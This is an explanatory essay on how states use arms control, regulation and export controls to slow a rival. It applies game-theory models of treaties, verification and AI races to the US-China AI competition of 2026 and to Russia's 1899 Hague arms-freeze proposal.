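# Arms control and regulation as tools for slowing a rival's AI development

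## Arms control as a way to slow a rival, and the AI race of 2026

States can use arms control to make war less likely, but they can also use it, and regulation more broadly, to slow a rival. In September 2026, people on both sides of the US-China AI race feared that the other side would do this. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, warned that China could gain if the United States held back its AI in the expectation that China would too, but China did not, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, described Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

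Amodei worried that a party would cheat on an agreement, while the Global Times objected to terms that would hold China back even if nobody cheated.

### Three ways to gain from a rival's restraint

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as any agreement between states, whether a treaty or a tacit understanding, to control how they research, build, field or use a weapon. The crudest way to exploit such an agreement is an *insincere commitment*, a promise of restraint that a state plans to break while the other side keeps it. The state usually retains the staff, designs or factories it would need for *breakout*, a rapid move from apparent compliance to the banned capability.

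Insincere commitment is a narrower category than cheating. An *opportunist* signs a limit and cheats whenever cheating benefits it more than complying, which may not happen for years. A new government may also drop a promise that its predecessor meant to keep. A violation discovered a decade after the signing therefore does not by itself show that the state signed insincerely.

*Verification*, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement, guards against both the liar and the opportunist. Its effectiveness depends on the *detection probability*, the chance of discovering cheating early enough to respond. An inspector who finds a hidden factory a week after the weapons have left it has discovered the cheating too late.

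States also differ in how strongly their courts, legislatures, press and whistleblowers hold them to their promises, a difference called *enforcement asymmetry*. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, though domestic institutions in democracies could make a government somewhat more likely to keep complying after its opponent had stopped. This evidence concerns armies in wartime, whose violations are often hard to hide, so it applies only loosely to a secret laboratory in peacetime.

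A state can also gain from arms control without lying. A *lopsided limit* is one that both sides may obey but that restricts one of them much more than the other. Sometimes the terms are unequal, but perhaps more often equal terms have unequal effects because the two sides have different forces. The historian John Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, gives several Cold War examples. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles of certain ranges for both superpowers but did not limit missiles launched from aircraft and ships. The Soviet Union could still compete in the air and at sea, where the United States had better geography and more useful allies. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, of 1991, made the Soviets dismantle half of their heavy intercontinental missiles and cut the total load their missiles could carry by nearly 50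 percent. It required no similar cuts from the United States, which had no such heavy missiles and was already under the weight limit. In private, Maurer writes, American leaders stressed that reductions would stop the Soviets from answering more accurate American missiles with larger numbers of their own.

The remaining form of the tactic needs no agreement between governments. A state can encourage restraint within its rival's domestic politics by funding, amplifying or covertly imitating groups there that want a technology slowed. If this works, the rival's own voters, courts and legislators impose the limit. Enforcement asymmetry matters here too, because the tactic has the most potential in countries where the public can block development. Its effect is hard to prove because such groups nearly always exist already and have their own reasons, such as concern about noise from a data center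 planned nearby. Evidence that a foreign state amplified a campaign is therefore not evidence that the state caused the result or that the campaigners were wrong.

All of this depends on somebody in the rival country choosing restraint. *Export controls*, by contrast, are national rules that deny a rival goods such as advanced chips, and they can work without the rival's consent or anyone's trust in a promise. Their success depends on how well the rival can smuggle the goods, find substitutes or build them at home.

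In practice, proposals to slow everyone and measures to slow a rival get mixed up. Amodei's September essay argued for slowing the industry, but it also urged the American government to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A slowdown that treats everyone alike becomes lopsided when it is combined with a chip ban on one side, and Chinese readers understandably treated the two proposals as one. Export controls can also become a bargaining chip in talks about agreed limits. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), China has often made looser chip controls a condition for talking about AI at all. The article also cites a Chinese government adviser who says Beijing may no longer feel the need, now that its laboratories are doing so well.

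### Disarmament, stability and advantage

A state can try to gain from a treaty without acting in bad faith. Maurer's longer essay, *The Purposes of Arms Control*, helps show this by sorting arms control according to what its supporters believe causes war.

Some people blame war on the arms industry and the habits of mind around it, and they want *disarmament*, meaning fewer weapons and weaker institutions for making them. Others blame particular weapons, especially those that give an edge to whoever shoots first. They want *stability*, which means restricting such weapons while leaving alone the ones that help a defender or make retaliation certain. Still others blame aggressive states. They seek *advantage*, because they think a treaty that leaves an aggressive state weaker than its peaceful neighbors makes war less likely. Maurer uses *arms control for advantage* to mean negotiating limits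 to improve one's own competitive position.

Maurer argues that this last approach has a clear logic for preventing war and is more than a "cynical ploy", but also sets out its weak points. Scholars disagree about which kinds of state start wars, or whether the kind of state explains wars at all. They also disagree about how much an advantage in weapons adds to deterrence, particularly between nuclear powers, where a small arsenal may deter about as well as a large one. Some critics think negotiations merely ratify the existing balance. A further problem, beyond those Maurer lists, may be that nearly every government considers itself the peaceful one.

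A single treaty can serve all three purposes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defense sites each. American diplomats wanted it because they thought missile defenses were destabilizing. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird came to want tight limits because Congress would not pay for a large American system, and a treaty would hold the Soviets to the same low level while American research continued. In the 1980s, campaigners for nuclear disarmament also supported the treaty, as a foundation for deep cuts in offensive missiles.

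Laird plainly hoped to come out ahead. But officials who shared his view also insisted on a clause letting either country withdraw, because they saw the treaty as a temporary tool that might outlive its use. Planning to withdraw openly is different from planning to cheat. An official who writes "this will help us" in a private memo is seeking advantage, but showing that the commitment was insincere would require more evidence, such as a secret program already under way or an order to prepare one.

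Maurer suggests several reasons a rival might sign a treaty designed to weaken it. A state that wants stability may be tricked, as American theorists constantly feared the Soviets would do to the United States. A leader who is weak at home may need the political benefits of a deal badly enough to accept poor terms, as some observers think Mikhail Gorbachev did. The treaty may also give each side something different. In 1922, Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States, and the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Or the two governments may forecast the future differently, each expecting its own position to improve with time. A state can therefore accept a lopsided limit without being fooled, and it may not be clear at the signing which side the limit favors.

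Maurer's 2018 article ended by urging American leaders to consider how limits on emerging technologies, including AI, could be designed to favor the United States. This was one scholar's advice and is not evidence of what any later government or company intended. Still, a Chinese official who had read it would have some reason to examine an American proposal closely.

### Who is ahead in AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies lead in it, though the size of their lead depends on the measure. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0.

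The percentage is not very informative, because the zero on a rating scale is arbitrary. If the Index is using the chess-style ratings common on chatbot leaderboards, as earlier editions did, a 39-point lead is narrow, since people comparing answers from the two models would prefer the American one's about 56 times in 100. The comparison also covers only public models, and companies in both countries have released stronger ones since.

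The gap in computing power is far wider. *Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. More of it lets a laboratory train larger models, try more ideas and serve more users. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites an estimate that China has one-seventh as much compute as the United States. Washington can also ration compute, at least in part, because the American company Nvidia designs roughly 90 percent of the world's specialized AI processors, by Hajdari's account. Industry observers cited by Hajdari say that many Chinese laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training and have used what they have to make their models more capable.

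Because the gap between the United States and China is small on one measure and large on the other, limits that sound alike can favor opposite sides. Suppose the United States has seven units of compute and China has one.

- A freeze at present levels stops both from growing and fixes the ratio at seven to one for as long as the freeze lasts.
- A common ceiling of three units makes the United States give up more than half of its compute, while China may triple its own.
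- A ceiling on how capable a model may be, set a little above today's best, would stop both countries at nearly the same point, and much of the American surplus in compute would lose its value in the race.

All of these rules apply to both countries in the same words. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and a compute freeze looks much like one. Most proposals in 2026 were for *pacing*, deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without halting development. Hajdari reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petitioned the American government in July to help bring it about. Pacing raises a milder form of the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether the follower may keep catching up while the leader slows.

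AI is also harder to limit than missiles because it is a general-purpose technology. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, since private engineers mostly develop it and it has countless uses outside the military. A model that finds bugs in a bank's software can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, whereas nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and a narrow role in the economy. An inspector checking AI's military uses would therefore have to look into a country's economic secrets as well.

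A limit on frontier AI reduces a country's economic growth as well as its military power, so a government may refuse one without wanting to dominate others. A government may also turn inspectors away to protect trade secrets, so refusing AI inspections is weaker evidence of planned cheating than refusing inspection of a missile silo.

The high stakes of AI make agreement even harder. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the historical record that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable, and by that rule frontier AI is a poor candidate. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, citing AI's potential to amplify a state's power.

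### What to ask of an accusation

Whether the proposal dates from 1899 or 2026, a charge that a state is using limits against its rival turns on the same few questions:

1. Who proposed the limit?
2. Who was ahead at the time?
3. What would the limit have cost each side?
4. What evidence is there of the proposer's intent?
5. What happened?

At the White House on September 24, 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, urged safeguards on AI and President Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). This doesn't fit a simple version of the theory, in which the leader asks for a freeze and the follower refuses. Meanwhile, one of the most vocal American advocates of slowing down ran a leading AI company.

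How much each side would give up is usually the easiest thing to estimate, given the text of the proposal and a count of what each side has. Intent is the hardest, and the best evidence of it is what officials wrote to one another when they did not expect the rival to read it. Historians have a good deal of this material for the American side of the Cold War and much less for the Soviet side, where Maurer calls the evidence on motives limited and mixed. For the AI disputes of 2026, the archives in both countries are closed, which leaves public statements, conduct and incentives. Incentives prove little, because almost any limit helps somebody. Outcomes can also mislead. A treaty may collapse even though both parties signed it honestly, and if the rival rejects a proposal, nobody finds out whether the proposer would have kept its word.

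## The game theory of commitments that bind one side more than the other

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One of its standard examples, the prisoner's dilemma, shows how two states can end up racing when both would prefer a limit. Suppose states A and B each choose between restraining a technology and racing to develop it. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's, and zero is each state's payoff when both race.

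| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | −8, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, −8 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −8 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, when each would get 2 if both held back. These payoffs and all the numbers below for states A and B are illustrative, not measured, but they help show what makes a risky treaty worth signing and what makes cheating unprofitable.

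A treaty that is only a promise does not change the payoffs. Inspection changes them, because a state that discovers cheating early can go back to racing before it has lost much.

### An honest state decides whether to sign

Suppose B would keep its word and A might be an opportunist. Mutual compliance is worth *s* to each of them. If A cheats and B doesn't find out in time, B loses *L*. If B does find out in time, both go back to racing and B gets zero. Let *p* be the chance, in B's judgment, that A will comply, and let *d* be the detection probability. B should sign if

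p·s > (1 − p)(1 − d)·L

The left side is what B expects to gain from a partner that complies, and the right side is what it expects to lose to one that cheats undetected. With *s* = 2, *L* = 8 and no chance of detection, B should sign only if *p* is above 0.8. If B would catch half of all cheating, *p* only needs to be above 0.67.

Signing can therefore be a reasonable bet for B even if A later cheats. If B puts *p* at 0.85 and there is no inspection, signing is worth 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 8 = 0.5 on average, which is better than racing despite the 15% chance that A cheats.

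The formula also shows how two people in the same government can agree about the rival's character but disagree about the treaty. An official who thinks that losing an AI race would mean permanent subordination might put *L* at 98. Without inspection, that official would want *p* above 0.98. A colleague who thinks the loser could catch up later might accept 0.8.

### An opportunist decides whether to cheat

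A's choice depends on its gain from undetected cheating, *G*, and on what it pays if B exposes it, *F*, which might include sanctions and a worse reputation. Cheating beats complying while

(1 − d)·G − d·F > s

With *G* = 8 and *F* = 2, an opportunist gains from cheating only if *d* is below 0.6. Detection therefore limits the damage to B from cheating and can also deter an opportunist from trying. At *d* = 0.5 the opportunist still cheats, so B has to hope that A is sincere, but at *d* = 0.7 the opportunist complies and B no longer needs to know whether A is sincere. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and argues that a pact can work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and damaging enough to the cheater.

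The break-even detection probability is (G − s)/(G + F), so B can also make cheating less attractive by reducing *G*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this the main test of an AI agreement, with the most stable version being the one that gives the first state to defect the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. If the treaty cuts *G* from 8 to 4, the break-even probability falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

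In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower, also with illustrative payoffs. Relative to a race, compliance is worth 1.5 to each country and a successful secret breakout is worth 2.2, with no separate penalty for exposure. The formula then gives 0.7/2.2, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection would deter cheating.

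Gan points out that a breakout attempted at this threshold would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The follower complies only because compliance is worth nearly as much to it as a breakout. If the leader has underestimated how much the follower wants to win, a detection system of this quality gives the leader little protection.

### Shared danger

In the example so far, cheating hurts only the honest side. Suppose that A's undetected cheating also adds a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100 to A, such as losing control of a system that it built secretly and in a hurry. A's expected loss is 5, which reduces *G* from 8 to 3. The threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so even poor inspection will deter an opportunist.

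If the chance of catastrophe rises above 6 percent, *G* falls below *s* and A doesn't want to cheat even if nobody is watching. The game is then a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all tasks) is a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Losing control of a technology powerful enough to defeat any army would also be disastrous, and a rival might go to war to stop its development.

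*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma instead. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out danger from the technology itself, so slowing down for safety can only hurt a country whose rival continues. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes a similar payoff table to those who favor racing, and argues that they overestimate the rewards and overlook how racing encourages the opponent to race. Much of the disagreement over which game the United States and China are playing is about how large the shared danger is and whether governments take it into account.

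Governments may also disagree about the danger. If A privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, its *G* is 7 and it will cheat at any detection probability below about 0.56. If B puts the chance at 5 percent and assumes that A does too, B may settle for inspection that catches 30 percent of cheating, and A will cheat. A would also gain by persuading B that the technology is more dangerous than A believes.

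The danger of a race can also weaken the punishment for cheating. The calculations above assume that B resumes racing when it catches A, but B may not want to if the race could be catastrophic. Gan tried the model with risks from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research done during the pause has made a race more survivable.

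### How the form of a limit decides who gains

A state can also lose to a partner that never cheats. Suppose the leader's AI stands at 10 on some scale of capability, the follower's stands at 8, and each gains 2 a year. The follower is one year behind. Here is what happens under different rules, all of which both sides obey:

| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Effect on the lead |
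|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14 | 12 | Stays at one year |
| Nobody may go above 10 | 10 | 10 | Disappears after one year |
| Both go at half speed | 12 | 10 | Grows to two years |
| Only the leader goes at half speed | 12 | 12 | Disappears after two years |

Under the cap, the follower gives up nothing until it reaches 10. Halving both speeds keeps the gap at 2 points, but the follower now needs two years to cover that distance instead of one. If the leader's advantage comes from having time to use a new capability before its rival has it, the equal slowdown doubles that advantage.

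Real followers also learn from leaders by reading their papers and copying their methods, so a cap hurts the leader less than the table suggests. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six. These figures come from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time, and nobody has directly measured what share of a follower's progress comes from the leader.

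The extra time runs out if compute keeps growing during the pause. A follower that waits a year before cheating has more chips and needs only 8.6 months to catch up. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader's visible lead is the same, but the leader has less time to discover a breakout and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring.

With Gan's illustrative payoffs, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving that cost extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. An agreement between near-equals is even harder to sustain. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. A treaty that halts the training of new models but lets both countries build more data centers may therefore become easier to break every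 month.

### Why a state would accept a bad bargain

Uncertainty about intent is one reason, as the bet at *p* = 0.85 shows. But uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can also make arms control between enemies possible, according to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

The weakness at home that Maurer describes can also make a government more willing to sign. Suppose refusing would lower the payoff to B's government by 1, because voters want the treaty or protesters are demanding it. The government should then sign a treaty without inspection if *p* is above 0.7, instead of 0.8. Signing spares the government the political damage of refusing, but the whole country bears the loss if A cheats. This gap between the government's interests and the country's gives a foreign state a reason to encourage the protesters.

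A state may also accept a bad limit because the other side compensates it. If A offers B something worth 3 at the signing, such as trade or technology, B's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader in a technology race shares some technology with the laggard in return for the laggard leaving the race. The leader has an incentive to offer this only when the two aren't too close in capability.

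A lopsided limit may still be better than a race for the side that gains less. If a treaty is worth 5 to A and 0.5 to B, B still gets more than the zero it would get by racing. B should refuse only if it cares about its position relative to A, for instance because A could later use its greater gain against B. Military rivals often care about this, which makes unequal bargains harder to reach over weapons than over most kinds of trade.

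### When exposure hurts one side more

Identical rules can bind two states differently when exposure hurts one government more than the other. Suppose that B is now tempted as well, so that either state could gain 8 by cheating, and that inspectors would catch each half the time. In A, where the press can't report on the program and no court would hear a case about it, the government loses 2 if it is exposed. In B, exposure also brings lawsuits and perhaps a lost election, so the government loses 6. A cheats whenever *d* is below 0.6, while B cheats only when *d* is below about 0.43. If *d* is 0.5, the treaty restrains only B.

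Whistleblowers may widen the difference. An engineer in B who takes evidence of a secret project to a newspaper raises the chance of detection only for B. A therefore learns more about B's compliance than B learns about A's, even if the treaty gives both the same rights.

Democracies may also be slow to respond to the cheating they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington hesitates to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiations, and continues to comply long after its opponents have stopped. In the model, detection without a response doesn't benefit B. If B catches half of all cheating and responds to half of what it catches, its effective detection probability is 0.25, and it should sign only if *p* is above 0.75, instead of 0.67. But hesitating may sometimes be sensible, since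 evidence of a violation can be ambiguous and abandoning the treaty frees the rival from any remaining limits.

The institutions that make B easier to exploit also make its promises more credible. A state considering a treaty with B can assume a fairly high *p*, because breaking the promise would hurt B's government at home. Katzke and Futerman mention public statements as a weak kind of *commitment device*, something that makes it in a state's interest to keep its word by changing its payoffs. Such statements have more force where journalists and opposition parties can hold a leader to them, so a closed state has to provide something else to earn the same trust.

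### Costly signals

Spending money is not a good way for a state to show that it is sincere. Suppose inspectors would catch 30 percent of cheating. An opportunist then expects to get 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5 from a treaty, while a sincere state expects 2. The opportunist can therefore afford a larger gift to B at the signing, so a very generous offer may be a reason for suspicion.

Sending a useful signal has to hurt an opportunist more than a sincere state. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. When Gorbachev pulled Soviet forces out of Afghanistan and eastern Europe, he gave up positions that a leader planning to resume the contest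 would have wanted to keep.

In the worked example, B might ask that, before the treaty takes effect, A dismantle the factory it would need for a breakout. This might reduce a sincere A's payoff by 1, because the treaty could fail and leave A unprepared, but A would still gain 1 overall. Losing the factory might reduce an opportunist's *G* from 8 to 2, so cheating would be worth only 0.8, less than the 2 from complying. B benefits whether or not an opportunist agrees, because one that refuses has given B a reason to doubt it, and one that agrees no longer has a reason to cheat.

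Scholars disagree about how often such a signal exists. In Yoder and Haynes's (2020) account, offensive realists think states have to assume the worst about each other, while their critics think a peaceful state can always find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be convincing but is safe enough to risk. AI is probably one of the harder cases. A laboratory can't unlearn a training method, and a country that gave up a large share of its chips would also give up ordinary business.

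Some gestures of good faith also show a rival how far ahead the sender is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous AI capability only after seeing firm evidence of it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it may also reveal that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival sometimes responds by speeding up its own research. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. Ding finds that voluntary warnings still lower the risk of a shared accident overall if reducing that risk is the laboratory's only reason to warn.

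### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer an explanation for why states don't agree to more inspection, even though it can solve many problems. They argue that fear of cheating alone doesn't prevent arms control, because a state can usually prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. In their model, if inspection only revealed whether a state was complying, some level of it would make a deal possible no matter how tempting cheating was.

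But inspectors also learn other things, such as where a military base is vulnerable or which officers might join a coup. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If useful secrets leak quickly as inspection increases, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

A simplified version fits the example of A and B. Suppose inspection exposes secrets worth 5*d* to the inspected state. Deterring the opportunist takes a *d* of 0.6, which exposes secrets worth 3, more than the 2 that compliance brings. An honest state would accept a *d* of at most 0.4, so there is no deal. If the shared danger from the earlier example lowers the deterrence threshold to 0.2, any *d* between 0.2 and 0.4 will work. Fear of a catastrophe can thus make a treaty possible by reducing the inspection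 needed for deterrence.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no hidden weapons, but its obstruction looked like evidence that it did. The inspections never gave the outside world enough confidence that the programs had ended, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

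Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a broad arms agreement would have needed, because it feared exposing its military weakness. France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could count without entering the other's territory.

In a country with a free press and privately owned sites, inspectors learn relatively little that a careful newspaper reader wouldn't already know. A government that hides the condition of its army and economy has more to lose from the same visit. Equal inspection rights can therefore constrain the more closed country more, even when the country proposing them only wants to prevent cheating.

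The type of weapon also matters. Coe and Vaynman note that warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian vessels, while cyber weapons have neither property. Frontier AI is closer to cyber weapons because it has both civilian and military uses, although the data centers used to train it are large.

### What a good record of compliance means

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In the 1990s some scholars took this as evidence that treaties need little enforcement, and that violations mostly come from vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that states choose which treaties to sign, and usually choose ones that require little of them.

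They compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras. The orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than the others, but they may have switched to easier music, which a count of wrong notes wouldn't show.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's *depth* as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of two countries reducing tariffs, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

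A good record on shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of whether states would keep a deep one, such as a long pause in frontier AI. It is also weak evidence of their motives, because a lopsided limit may be shallow for the state that proposed it and deep for its rival. The proposer can then comply perfectly for decades while giving up almost nothing, and point to its record as proof of good faith.

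### Models of an AI race

Formal models of AI races usually leave out treaties and focus on how much safety competitors will sacrifice to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early and influential example. In its model, each team draws a capability at random and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. *Enmity* measures how bad it is for a team if another team wins, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

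In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, where capability and safety both range from 0 to 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance rises to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. The chance is also 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 0, 56 and 42 percent, respectively.

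The finding that information is dangerous seems to conflict with the earlier case for inspection because it rests on different assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level once, with no chance to make a deal or respond to what others do, so a team can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice to compete. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reports a later result by Emery-Xu and colleagues that publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

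*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, while society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that safety level, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they pace themselves. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

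In the paced outcome of the model, a firm that has fallen behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until its rival or the safety level catches up. Restraint can be in the leader's own interest even though it lets the follower close the gap, so a leader that pauses has not necessarily been tricked. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

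*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, and that pausing removes the risk. The states end up in one of four "worlds," depending on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains. In two of these, the states either both pause or both race, regardless of how much they trust each other. In a third, they would both pause if they trusted each other.

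The remaining world, called Subversion, is closest to the fears of people like Dario Amodei. The leader fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, so it pauses. The laggard, which has signed no agreement and told no lies, sees a small chance to overtake and races. Roussel and colleagues argue that growing public fear of superintelligence makes a mutual pause more likely. This may be right if the fear grows in both countries, but if it grows only in the leading country, the leader could end up pausing alone.

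A little experimental evidence suggests that laggards behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game is a weak guide to what a government would do, but Gan's model gives a similar reason for concern. If the follower expects 45 percent rather than half of the control over AI after an open race, it gains less from cooperating and is more tempted by a secret breakout. The agreement then stays workable for about 11 months instead of 19.

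## Russia's 1899 arms freeze proposal and the Washington naval ratios of 1922

Russia was falling behind in armaments when it asked for a limit on them in 1898. On August 24, its foreign minister, Mikhail Muravyov, gave foreign diplomats in St. Petersburg a note in the name of Tsar Nicholas II, inviting their governments to a conference on reducing the "excessive armaments which weigh upon all nations". The note surprised Europe because Russia had the largest army on the continent and Nicholas had no reputation as a pacifist.

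### The guns Russia could not afford

The immediate cause of Russia's proposal was probably a new kind of field gun. An older gun's recoil threw the whole carriage backwards, and the crew had to push it into place and aim again. A quick-firing gun absorbed the recoil, so it could fire many more shells a minute. By Easter 1898 Germany and France had finished re-equipping their armies with improved artillery, and Russia and Austria-Hungary faced the same expense, according to the Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), which retells a report by the London Daily Telegraph's St. Petersburg correspondent.

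Russia's war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, pointed out that if Russia and Austria both bought the guns, neither would gain on the other, so he suggested that they agree not to buy them. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, thought Austria was sure to refuse and would take the offer as a sign that Russia was short of money. He suggested asking all the powers to economize instead. A council of ministers rejected Kuropatkin's plan and approved a draft of the circular.

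This story comes from one journalist, who knew Witte and published it nine years later, and it flatters Witte. The evidence for the financial motive is stronger. The historian Carlton Hayes, in an extract on Econlib, writes that Witte pushed the Tsar and Muravyov into the proposal for "very realistic considerations". According to an EBSCO reference article, Russia could not compete in the arms race, and Witte hoped a ten-year moratorium would bring the leading military states down to Russia's level.

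### What Russia proposed and why it failed

Although the first circular mentioned reductions, Russia mainly wanted a freeze. Hawkins (1986) writes in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that the conference was meant to stop the growth of armaments without disturbing their current level or the balance of power. A second circular, in January 1899, made this clearer. When the conference met at The Hague in May, the Russian delegates asked for a five-year halt to increases in army budgets and in the number of soldiers stationed at home, and a three-year halt for naval budgets. They also wanted to ban new types of weapon.

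Russia's 1899 proposal would have preserved its largest advantage by freezing the number of soldiers, and kept it out of an arms race it was losing by banning new weapons. The proposal exempted colonial troops, which suited Russia because its Asian territories adjoined its European ones.

The German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, told the conference that Germans were not collapsing under the weight of military taxes. He also argued that the number of soldiers was a poor measure of strength, because a country's defense also depended on its railways, fortresses, schools and length of military service. Russia could have kept its promise about troop numbers while building railways that brought those troops to the German border faster. Every member of a committee of military delegates except the Russian agreed that fixing numbers without regulating everything else would be very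 difficult.

Other governments had their own reasons to refuse the freeze. France was Russia's ally, but it hoped to recover Alsace and Lorraine from Germany and didn't want to make the existing balance permanent. William Day, the American secretary of state, wrote in a September 1898 letter, *Mr. Day to Mr. Hitchcock*, that the United States could not reduce its forces during its war with Spain. He added that even its wartime forces were probably far smaller than the European powers would accept for themselves in peacetime.

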